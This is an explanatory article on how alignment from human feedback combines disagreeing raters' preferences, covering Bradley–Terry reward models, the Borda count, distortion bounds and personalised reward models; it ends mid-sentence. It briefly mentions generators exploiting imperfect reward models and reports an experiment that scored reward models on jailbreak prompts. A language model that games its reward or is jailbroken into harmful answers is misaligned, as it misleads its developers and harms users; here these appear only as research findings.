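# How language-model alignment combines many raters' opinions: reward models, generators and group welfare

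## Raters who disagree, and the two models that learn from them

Alignment from human feedback is a family of methods that use people's judgments of a language model's answers to steer what the model writes. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT's success. The people who judge the answers, called raters or annotators, often disagree, and every method handles their disagreement in some way, even if it just ignores it.

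### How feedback trains a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that at this stage it tends to reproduce whatever patterns its training data held, including harmful ones. It is also poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave an untuned model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then moved on to unrelated text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model trained on feedback gave only the name and the dates of office.

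The standard alignment recipe has three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further to imitate chosen examples of good answers. The result is the generator, the model that writes responses. In the second step, the generator produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and raters either pick the better one or score each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. It is usually also a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each response. In the third step, the generator writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the generator from drifting too far from where it began, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a generator optimised too hard against it will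 produce responses that score well but that people don't want.

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for response y. The probability that a rater prefers y to y′ depends only on how much higher y scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives about 88. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected response scores well above the chosen one.

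Only differences between scores matter, so adding a hundred points to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, which makes it awkward to add up different people's scores.

The formula also cannot distinguish raters who firmly disagree from raters who are undecided. Suppose a hundred raters compare two responses and sixty prefer the first. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every rater had a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first response on any given day. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and their disagreements are noisy readings of one common truth. When that assumption fails, fitting the reward model amounts to holding a vote, and under idealised conditions the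 scores rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

Developers can also use a reward model without the third step. In reranking, or best-of-N sampling, the generator produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This leaves the generator unchanged. If developers then fine-tune it on the highest-scoring responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

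Much of the feedback in current pipelines comes from other language models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a machine comparison costs less than a cent. He still expects human data to have a role because, as a rule of thumb, it is noisy but has little bias, whereas machine feedback is consistent but biased. It is not clear that a consistent machine judge can replace human raters in a method meant to learn how people differ.

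### Mistakes, tastes and values

Disagreement among raters is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets that had previously included only the combined verdicts. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of responses, and they disagreed about which response was better on about 39 per cent of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per pair, they disagreed on 24 per cent. Both counts leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

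One prompt in MultiPref is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The first response is that there are none, and the second lists some. Two careful raters can read both and still choose differently because their values differ, so clearer instructions would not make them agree.

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of response pairs that split raters and found that the most frequent cause was length. Some people wanted the long answer and others the short one in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting, literary taste and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Safety refusals, where a clash of values might be expected, figured in 16 per cent of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in a response, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14 per cent of the MultiPref sample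 and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Most of these splits therefore reflect real differences between people, but many of those differences are about length or formatting.

Some variation in ratings is error rather than a difference of views, and systems don't need to respect it. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, collected in live conversations with 21 language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched it for repeated exchanges in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found a participant who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

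Some cases fall between the two. Another PRISM participant scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. On that reading, the rater had real reasons for both scores but no settled way of weighing them.

Errors apparently do not cancel out over many raters in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half, and dropping the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this may be an artefact, because a person who rates nearly everything at the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such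 filtering yields a better reward model. Even so, the claim that averaging removes noise needs checking for each dataset.

The line between noise and signal is partly a design decision. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models variation between raters as disagreement only when it leaves the order of two responses unchanged, as when one rater calls them good and normal and another calls them good and bad. That definition excludes the quarrel over the pet. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation from random variation, on the grounds that a model can learn only the systematic part. This test is useful in practice, but it needs data that show which rater gave each judgment.

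How to treat disagreement also depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes between raters who apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. If raters only stand in for the designers, a dissenting label is a mistake and the designers may overrule it. If raters supply evidence, a split over whether a sentence is true suggests that someone is wrong, but a split over whether it offends the community may itself be the fact in question. If raters have authority, a dissenting label is a vote, and the method of counting votes needs a moral defence.

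### What a rater leaves behind

What a training method can do with disagreement among raters depends on the data it collects. The simplest data is an anonymous label, which records which of two responses a rater preferred but not who the rater was. Such labels are enough for the standard method, but once they are pooled, nobody can tell whether the same people were outvoted every time.

Tying each label to the person who gave it preserves that information. Lambert once suggested in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a simple sign-in form on the labelling page would be enough, and that the reward model could then take the rater's characteristics as an extra input. PRISM went further and linked every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the rater.

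In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings with rater identifiers attached. The second model learned a block of numbers for each rater, which goes in front of the prompt and shifts the response towards that person's taste. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants came back and talked to both models without knowing which was which. The personalised model had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one. This may be because participants have similar tastes, or because there was too little data on each of them, since PRISM has about 45 ratings per participant on average.

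An identifier is also limited to people who have already rated something. The personalised model in that experiment gives every newcomer the same generic block of numbers.

The third kind of record is a written opinion, a short text in which a person states a view in their own words. It avoids the problem because a language model can take it as input even if the writer has never rated anything. But people have to write the text, and it may leave out the consideration that would decide how they react to a particular response.

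### One opinion for the reward model, all of them for the generator

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at DeepMind and designed to use written opinions to help small groups of people in Britain find common ground on political questions. Each participant wrote a short opinion, a 70-billion-parameter language model proposed statements the group might endorse, and participants rated how far they agreed. The researchers recruited new people for every session, so a reward model that relied on rater identifiers would have been useless.

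One question was whether to lower road speed limits. The first participant was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits, citing pollution, fuel, tyre dust and deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system generated a statement that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter in places such as around schools, and that there should be more education about the effects of speed on fuel use and pollution. The statement included the second participant's concerns about fuel and pollution, but its conclusion on limits was the opposite of theirs.

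Producing such a statement takes two models, which receive different inputs. The generator has the question and everyone's opinions in its prompt and writes 16 candidate statements. The reward model takes the question, one opinion and one candidate, and predicts a score for how much the writer of that opinion would agree with the candidate. For a group of five, it runs five times on each candidate, giving 80 scores in all. A social welfare function, a formula such as the mean, then combines each candidate's five scores into one group score, and the candidate with the highest group score wins.

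Every rating comes from one person, and a reward model that predicts individual ratings can be used to predict who would object to what. A generator needs more than one opinion in its prompt, because with only one it is unlikely to write a compromise except by luck. Only the formula that combines the individual scores introduces a preference for compromise. Because the formula is separate from both models, the designers can replace it without retraining either.

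### Three routes, and three senses of pluralism

Alignment methods handle disagreement among raters in three broad ways. The most common pools all labels into a single reward model, then trains the generator against it or uses it to rerank the generator's responses. The consensus system of Bakker and colleagues scores each response once per person and then combines the scores. The third trains the generator to reproduce the spread of opinion, so that it gives different answers on different occasions, in the proportions found among people.

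Much of the literature discusses these aims as pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model responds faithfully from whatever perspective it is told to adopt. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a specified population does.

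*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates three kinds of pluralism with an invented city that is considering more car-free streets. Half the residents want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep things as they are. An Overton-pluralistic answer sets out all three positions. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, argues consistently from that priority. A distributional model supports broad expansion in about half its answers when asked the question many times.

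If a model is to present every reasonable answer, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and giving every fringe view equal room creates a false balance. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population's opinions repeats the harmful ones in proportion, and for a general-purpose chatbot it is unclear which population to match.

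The third route aims at distributional pluralism by definition. The consensus system is harder to classify because it produces one text, which may or may not mention every reasonable view, and does not try to match how common each view is. In the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, it most closely resembles a jury-pluralistic test, which explicitly models the ratings of individual people. That test measures whether the members of the group would endorse the text, so a statement can score well even if it omits a reasonable position.

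## One reward model trained on everyone's labels

Training one reward model on everyone's labels implicitly applies a rule for combining their opinions. Under idealised conditions, that rule amounts to a Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century.

### Why the pooled reward follows the Borda count

Take one prompt and a set of candidate responses. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, and suppose that developers form each comparison by drawing two responses at random from the set. The Borda score of y is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

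Borda(y) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the pooled reward ranks responses by this score. The proof assumes enough comparisons to determine P exactly, and a reward model that can give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

Consider what happens to the Bradley–Terry loss when the score r(y) rises slightly. In comparisons with z, a share P(y ≻ z) of raters choose y, and on their labels the loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − 1, which is a decrease. The other raters choose z, and on their labels it changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)), which is an increase. Weighting these rates by the two shares gives

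σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)

This is the win rate that the model predicts for y against z, minus the actual win rate. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference, so these gaps must average to zero over all z:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, because z always ranges over the same set. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The fitted scores reproduce each response's overall win rate, but they may be wrong about particular pairs.

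Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. They treat the rater's identity as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Other cases are a rater's mood, or instructions that differ between batches of labels. Whatever the hidden context is, the pooled reward combines its different values by Borda count.

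They also note that if raters always choose the response they value more, and all responses are equally likely to come up, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. Each rater contributes one percentile, however much they care about the outcome.

Borda seems a reasonable way to settle disagreements, because it favours responses that most people rank fairly high over responses that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that it gives bland answers an advantage. It also gives raters a reason to vote insincerely, since they can help a favourite by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when they think the other response is worse.

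Before training, many developers replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule. Every P(y ≻ z) becomes either 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate depends only on how many other responses a majority prefers it to. Ranking responses by that count is the Copeland rule, which treats a 51 per cent majority the same as a unanimous one.

### A slight majority and a strong minority

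Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and we can measure how much each rater values each response on a scale from 0 to 1. For 51 of them, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5. For the other 49, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.9. The average value is about 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B.

If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins by 51 to 49. The best-fitting reward gap is log(51/49), or about 0.04. Reranking returns A every time, however small the gap. Reinforcement learning can also magnify the gap. Suppose the model starts out giving A and B equally often, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.02. Ideal training would multiply the odds of A by e^(0.04/0.02), or about 7.4, so the model would give A about 88 per cent of the time. If the developers first reduce the labels for each comparison to the majority choice, the data look unanimous, and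 training the reward model widens the gap without limit unless something such as regularisation stops it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for them but seriously harms students who need the money to attend.

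The same paper proves that the pooled reward can misorder responses even when, for every pair of responses, most raters prefer the one with the higher average value, so majorities that favor the worse response are not the only cause. It also proves that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such labels, however many there are. The pooled reward and average value do generally agree on the order if disagreement is just noise with the same distribution for every response, which is again the assumption that raters are interchangeable.

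Average value isn't obviously the right target either. A method that fully counted strength of feeling would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Borda count ignores strength of feeling, so it fails the students who need the grant, but it also protects against fanatics.

### What win rates leave undetermined

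Real raters are less predictable than those in the example. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, and someone who strongly prefers B will almost never choose A. This wavering carries some information about intensity. To model it, give each rater their own Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater chooses y over z) = σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

The rater's utility for a response, u, is between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply choices follow utilities. With η = 5, the 51 raters who slightly prefer A choose it only 62 per cent of the time, while the other 49 choose B 98 per cent of the time. B now wins about two thirds of the comparisons, which is the right result.

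A single reward model trained on everyone's labels doesn't always favour the response with the higher average utility. Let η be about 4.6, so that a rater picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time. Suppose that 18.7 per cent of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and that the remaining 81.3 per cent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority chooses B only about 61 per cent of the time. Overall, each response wins half the comparisons, although A's average utility is 0.187 and B's is only 0.081.

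Swapping A and B throughout gives a different population, in which B is the better response, but the win rates are still even. Nobody can tell from those win rates which population the raters came from, even with a million more labels.

This happens because σ is steepest near zero, so the first small amount of preference changes a rater's choices a lot, and further amounts change them less and less. If the probability of a vote rose in a straight line with utility, adding up votes would be as good as adding up utilities. Because the curve flattens instead, many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones whose total is larger.

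### How much a pooled reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

Distortion measures the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best response for the average rater, and a distortion of 3 means it can yield only a third of the achievable utility.

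Some loss is unavoidable if each rater supplies only one comparison. To see why, place response A from the last example among a large number of responses that everyone values exactly as they value B. Every contest is now an even split, so no method can do better than guess, and a guess will almost always land on a response worth 0.081 instead of the one worth 0.187. That is a factor of 2.3. Shrinking the majority's slight preference towards zero gives the general lower bound:

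(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is about 2.34 at η = 4.6, and close to η/2 when η is large. The more reliably raters choose what they prefer, the worse the guarantee becomes, because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

The Borda winner's worst-case loss exceeds the lower bound above at every value of η. When η is large, the loss is at least about η, which is twice the lower bound. It is never more than the square of the lower bound. At η = 4.6, the formulas give a range of about 3.1 to 5.5. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on the win rates without turning them into scores, achieves the lower bound exactly.

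All this assumes that the developers are free to choose any response. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits their choice, and Gölz and colleagues show that the loss from a pooled reward can then grow exponentially with η. In their example, most people love response C, but the generator hardly ever writes it. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. Most raters find A mildly useful and B worthless, but both lose to C so often that a tiny minority who love B can give it a higher win rate than A. The reward model therefore scores B above A. Since the penalty prevents the generator from switching to C, training moves it towards B instead of A.

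The example relies on comparisons that include many responses the generator wouldn't produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses come from the generator itself, which is a common way to collect data. Halpern and colleagues list a follow-up co-written by Haghtalab and subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so the exponential result may matter less than it first appears. Distortion is also a worst case by definition, so it doesn't measure how much utility is lost with a typical dataset. The definition also requires one person's utility of 0.5 to mean the same as another's.

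The same mathematics applies to some public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and say which is better. The site then fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each model. By the reasoning above, the top-ranked model need not be the most useful to the average user. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, because uneven sampling of pairs can make the loss unlimited.

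### What a second comparison adds

Two populations could each split evenly between responses A and B but differ in how much people care. In one, nobody minds which response they get, while in the other, half the people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. One label per person gives the same result in both cases, so a developer who wanted to avoid polarising responses could not identify them from the labels.

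A second label from the same person helps because it shows whether that person's choices go together. If each rater compares response A with two of its many rivals, A still wins half of all its comparisons, but about 31 per cent of raters pick it twice because the devoted minority chooses it both times. For any other response, the figure is 25 per cent, the same as the chance of two heads in two coin tosses. The difference shows that A is the response people feel differently about, which the win rates could not show.

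A population in which the minority hates A and the majority slightly likes it would produce the same 31 per cent. Separating those cases requires more assumptions, for instance about how people's tastes depend on features of the responses. Halpern and colleagues describe two 2026 papers, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, that use models with such assumptions. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full distribution of tastes in the population, and developers can then optimise for whichever notion of group welfare they choose. Another group gets a similar result by asking each rater to pick the best of three responses, and a third proposes using the time people take to answer as a clue to how much they care.

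The extra labels help only if the method tracks which ones came from the same person, and a pooled reward model doesn't. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to Borda when each rater makes two or more comparisons. They adjust the population so that A, the response the minority values highly, narrowly loses every contest, and Borda then doesn't select it.

Even without rater identities, a reward model can learn that a response is controversial. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained theirs to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the labels say which response is more helpful and half say which is less harmful, without telling the model which was which. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward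 model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so on 4 per cent of prompts when trained only on the harmlessness labels, and on 25 per cent when trained on the combined labels. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range of scores, the rate fell to 13 per cent, and the model was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The disagreement in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well when raters have conflicting values. A wide range of scores also indicates only that people disagree, without identifying who holds which view.

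### How a unanimous preference can lose

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score every response independently. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it uses the same parameters for all responses, and adjusting the score of one changes the scores of others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that, because of this, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second.

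A small example shows how. Suppose the reward model sees only two features of a response, its length and its politeness, and adds them up with a weight on each. All raters like politeness. Sixty per cent of them like long answers and 40 per cent like short ones, and everyone cares more about length. Now consider these two comparisons:

- One response is a unit longer than the other, and they are equally polite. The longer one wins 60 per cent of the vote.
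- One response is two units longer and also one unit more polite. It still wins 60 per cent of the vote, because length decides everyone's choice.

A 60 per cent win rate requires a score gap of about 0.4 in both comparisons. The first comparison sets the weight on length at 0.4. In the second, 2 × 0.4 plus the weight on politeness must equal 0.4, so the weight on politeness is −0.4, and the reward model penalises politeness even though every rater likes it.

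Adding a comparison in which only politeness differs may not fix this. If one response is a hundredth of a unit more polite than the other, all the raters will choose it, but the two responses' scores will be nearly equal whatever the weight on politeness is, so the comparison has little influence on the fit. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the fitted weight is about −0.3, and the reward model ranks the response that every rater chose below the other one.

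The theorem covers a broad family of losses, including Bradley–Terry, for reward models that are linear in fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer models in 2026. Both results prove that the failure can happen but don't estimate how often it does. The conditions in the example are ordinary, though. Length was the most frequent cause of split votes in the datasets Zhang and colleagues examined, and a dominant feature can distort one that most people care about only a little.

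### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score also depends on which other responses are in the comparison set. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer A to B, so A has the higher reward. Then a paraphrase of B is added that everyone finds slightly clumsier than the original. A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons against either version. B wins 45 per cent against A but 100 per cent against its paraphrase, for an average of 72.5 per cent. B now has the higher reward, although no rater's preference between A and B has changed.

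The effect is subtler if raters have no clear preference between the two versions. Each extra copy of B gives comparisons with B more weight in every response's average, which helps the responses that do well against B and hurts the others. This matters for language models because a generator tends to produce a few basic answers in many wordings. The number of wordings then affects the rewards, even though that number depends on the generator, not on anyone's preferences.

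Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, prove that standard Bradley–Terry training has this weakness. They propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that a group of paraphrases together gets roughly the weight one of them would have alone. Adding another near-copy then changes the rewards very little. However, the method needs a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, and someone has to decide whether, for example, a blunt refusal and a gentle one count as the same answer.

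### An experiment on handling disagreement

The results above are mathematical. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens to actual language models when developers change whose ratings they use and how they combine them. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. They scored each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which produced 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. On average about three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases.

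Some of the differences were related to demographics. Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different subsets of the ratings. They used DPO, which Gölz and colleagues show to be equivalent to RLHF in their setting. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black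 participants'. In each case, the model with the better score was trained on ratings from the group that judged the original responses more harshly.

These effects are statistically significant but small, and raters within each group disagreed substantially. Toxicity ratings within each group scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Training a separate model for each group would therefore still combine labels from people who disagree substantially.

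How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference. The table gives the change in toxicity score compared with the same models before fine-tuning:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

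Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues plausibly conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the methods also differed in how much training data they kept. Keeping every rating gives the model more examples, while requiring unanimity discards most of them. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave one rating per response. Averaging did considerably better than majority voting and nearly as well as keeping every rating, so most of the benefit may come from preserving how strongly people felt rather than each person's separate judgment.

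The outcome measure limits what we can conclude about welfare. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched those of two human experts 85 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but nobody asked the original raters whether they preferred the fine-tuned models. Many of them might find a less toxic model less useful.

The researchers also varied the rating scale, which bears more directly on intensity. Training on the full five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242. The cut was 0.225 when they collapsed the same ratings into agree, neutral or disagree, and 0.198 when they dropped the neutral ratings and kept only agree or disagree. People who had been shown only two options might have answered differently.

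## Reward models that score for one rater at a time

A pooled reward model gives a response the same score for everyone. An individual reward model also receives information about one rater, such as text the person wrote or choices they made earlier, so it can score the same response high for one person and low for another.

How much this can help depends on how much raters disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, explain it as a game. A player has to guess which of two responses the next rater will prefer. Let z be the probability that a given rater prefers the first response, and let E stand for the average over raters. A player who doesn't know who the rater is can only back the favourite every time, and succeeds with probability

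max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

A player who learns the rater's identity before guessing can succeed with probability

E[max(z, 1 − z)]

which is never smaller. If 51 per cent of raters firmly prefer one response and 49 per cent firmly prefer the other, the uninformed player is right 51 per cent of the time and the informed player is always right.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) report in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that, on average, 63 per cent of the raters for each pair of responses in the MultiPref dataset chose the majority's response. Even a pooled reward model that matched the majority on every pair would therefore get 37 per cent of the individual labels wrong.

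### From six ratings to a score

The reward model of Bakker and colleagues scores a statement from the point of view of one written opinion. Both it and their generator are built on the language model Chinchilla. They started the reward model from the original Chinchilla rather than the fine-tuned generator because the two models' prompts were too different for the generator's training to help.

For training data, each participant rated six statements per question on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The generator wrote some of these statements with one or two of the group's opinions silently left out, so participants also rated statements written without their own opinion.

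Six ratings make 15 pairs, and in each pair the statement with the higher rating counts as the one the participant prefers. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa below 0.6, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance. This left 1,028 of 1,524 participants. The researchers also dropped all pairs in which the ratings were equal or only one point apart. Keeping pairs such as "agree" and "strongly agree" slowed training and made the predictions worse, even on test data that included such pairs.

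The first round of data collection yielded 6,639 pairs and the second 3,795, a total of 10,434, or about ten per reliable participant. Each participant's pairs overlap, since a statement can appear in up to five of them. The final model began to overfit before completing one pass through the data.

Bakker and colleagues trained the model with the standard cross-entropy loss for pairs. With q for the question, o for the opinion, and s⁺ and s⁻ for the statements the participant rated higher and lower, the loss for one pair is

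−log σ(r(q, o, s⁺) − r(q, o, s⁻))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with an opinion as an additional input. If two participants rank the same statements in opposite orders, their labels no longer contradict each other, because the two sets of labels are paired with different opinions.

The loss uses only the order of two ratings, so a 7 against a 2 counts the same as a 5 against a 3. It also depends only on differences between a person's predicted scores, so it doesn't determine that person's zero point. Shifting all of one person's scores by the same amount can't change which statement has the highest mean score in a group, but it can change which has the highest minimum.

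To test the model, the researchers measured how often it gave the higher score to the statement that a participant had rated higher. They compared it with six simple rules. One always picks the longer statement, and the other five pick the statement that shares more words or phrases with the opinion, using different measures of overlap. The reward model beat all six on questions not in its training data. The researchers show the accuracies only in a chart, but they report that the second round of data added about one percentage point. They trained each version only once, so a gain that small could be due to chance.

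These comparisons suggest that the model does more than match words. They don't show how much the opinion contributes, because none of the six rules is a reward model trained on the same ratings without the opinions. Such a model might predict many of the ratings just from how well each statement is written.

### Why the model receives only one opinion

When participants rated a statement, their screen showed the question, their own opinion and the statement. The reward model receives the same three things. During training sessions, participants didn't see the rest of the group's opinions, so those opinions could affect a rating only through the statement.

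A reward model that used everyone's opinions to score a statement for the whole group would need group labels. Five people who each rate six statements provide up to 75 individual comparisons, but only 15 group comparisons. The researchers would also have to decide before training what makes one statement better for a group than another. An individual model works for a group of any size and lets researchers choose that rule after training. Bakker and colleagues used this flexibility while collecting data, varying the rule for choosing which statements to show so that the reward model didn't train only on statements with a high predicted average.

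The disadvantage of scoring for one rater at a time is that the model cannot represent preferences that depend on other people. For example, someone might accept higher taxes only if everyone else in the group gives something up too, but a score based on that person's opinion alone can't reflect whether the others have done so.

### Rankings in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, also combines a generator with an individual reward model. Several of its developers describe it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The machine's "personalised reward model", trained on participants' rankings, predicts how the writer of an opinion would rank the candidate statements. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings. Since the rule uses only the order of each person's scores, raising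 all of one person's scores by five points wouldn't change the result.

This reward model is a relatively small, fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, which was already dated in 2024. It still predicted preferences better than a large language model that was state of the art at the time but hadn't been trained for the task. Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to fine-tuning on human preference data. The comparison doesn't show whether the best models of 2026 would also lose to a small, specialised one.

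### Learning a person's tastes from earlier choices

Written opinions are not always available, and a person's choices may show tastes that they would find hard to describe. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses comparisons that the person has already made. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns them into a list of numbers, z, and the reward model takes z as an input alongside the prompt x and the response y:

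z_i = Q(comparisons made by person i)

r_i(x, y) = R(x, y, z_i)

Here i labels the person, and the system learns Q and R together. z is a latent variable, meaning that nobody specifies what its numbers stand for. The encoder produces a range of plausible values for z, and training draws from that range at random. This teaches the reward model to give sensible scores even when z doesn't exactly match anyone in the training data. For a new user, the encoder produces a z from a few of their comparisons, without further training.

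The size of the learned scores can vary widely from user to user. The 2024 paper treats this mainly as an obstacle to reinforcement learning and proposes a classification method that keeps the scores within bounds. The variation would also distort any total taken across a group, because the users with the largest scores would dominate it.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) identifies another weakness. When there are few comparisons per person and the reward model is powerful, training can end with a model that ignores z and gives everyone the same scores, like a pooled model. One reason is that a z based on three or four comparisons is noisy, so early in training the reward model does better by relying on the response alone. Kim and Kim create an artificial counterpart to each rater, with every choice reversed,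 and use the pair to guide the encoder. A model that ignored z would have to give both the same scores, even though their choices are opposite. In their experiments, this reduced the problem and improved predictions.

### Shared components with personal weights

A simpler approach gives everyone the same set of reward components and lets each person weight them differently. With B components, R_1 to R_B, the score for person i is

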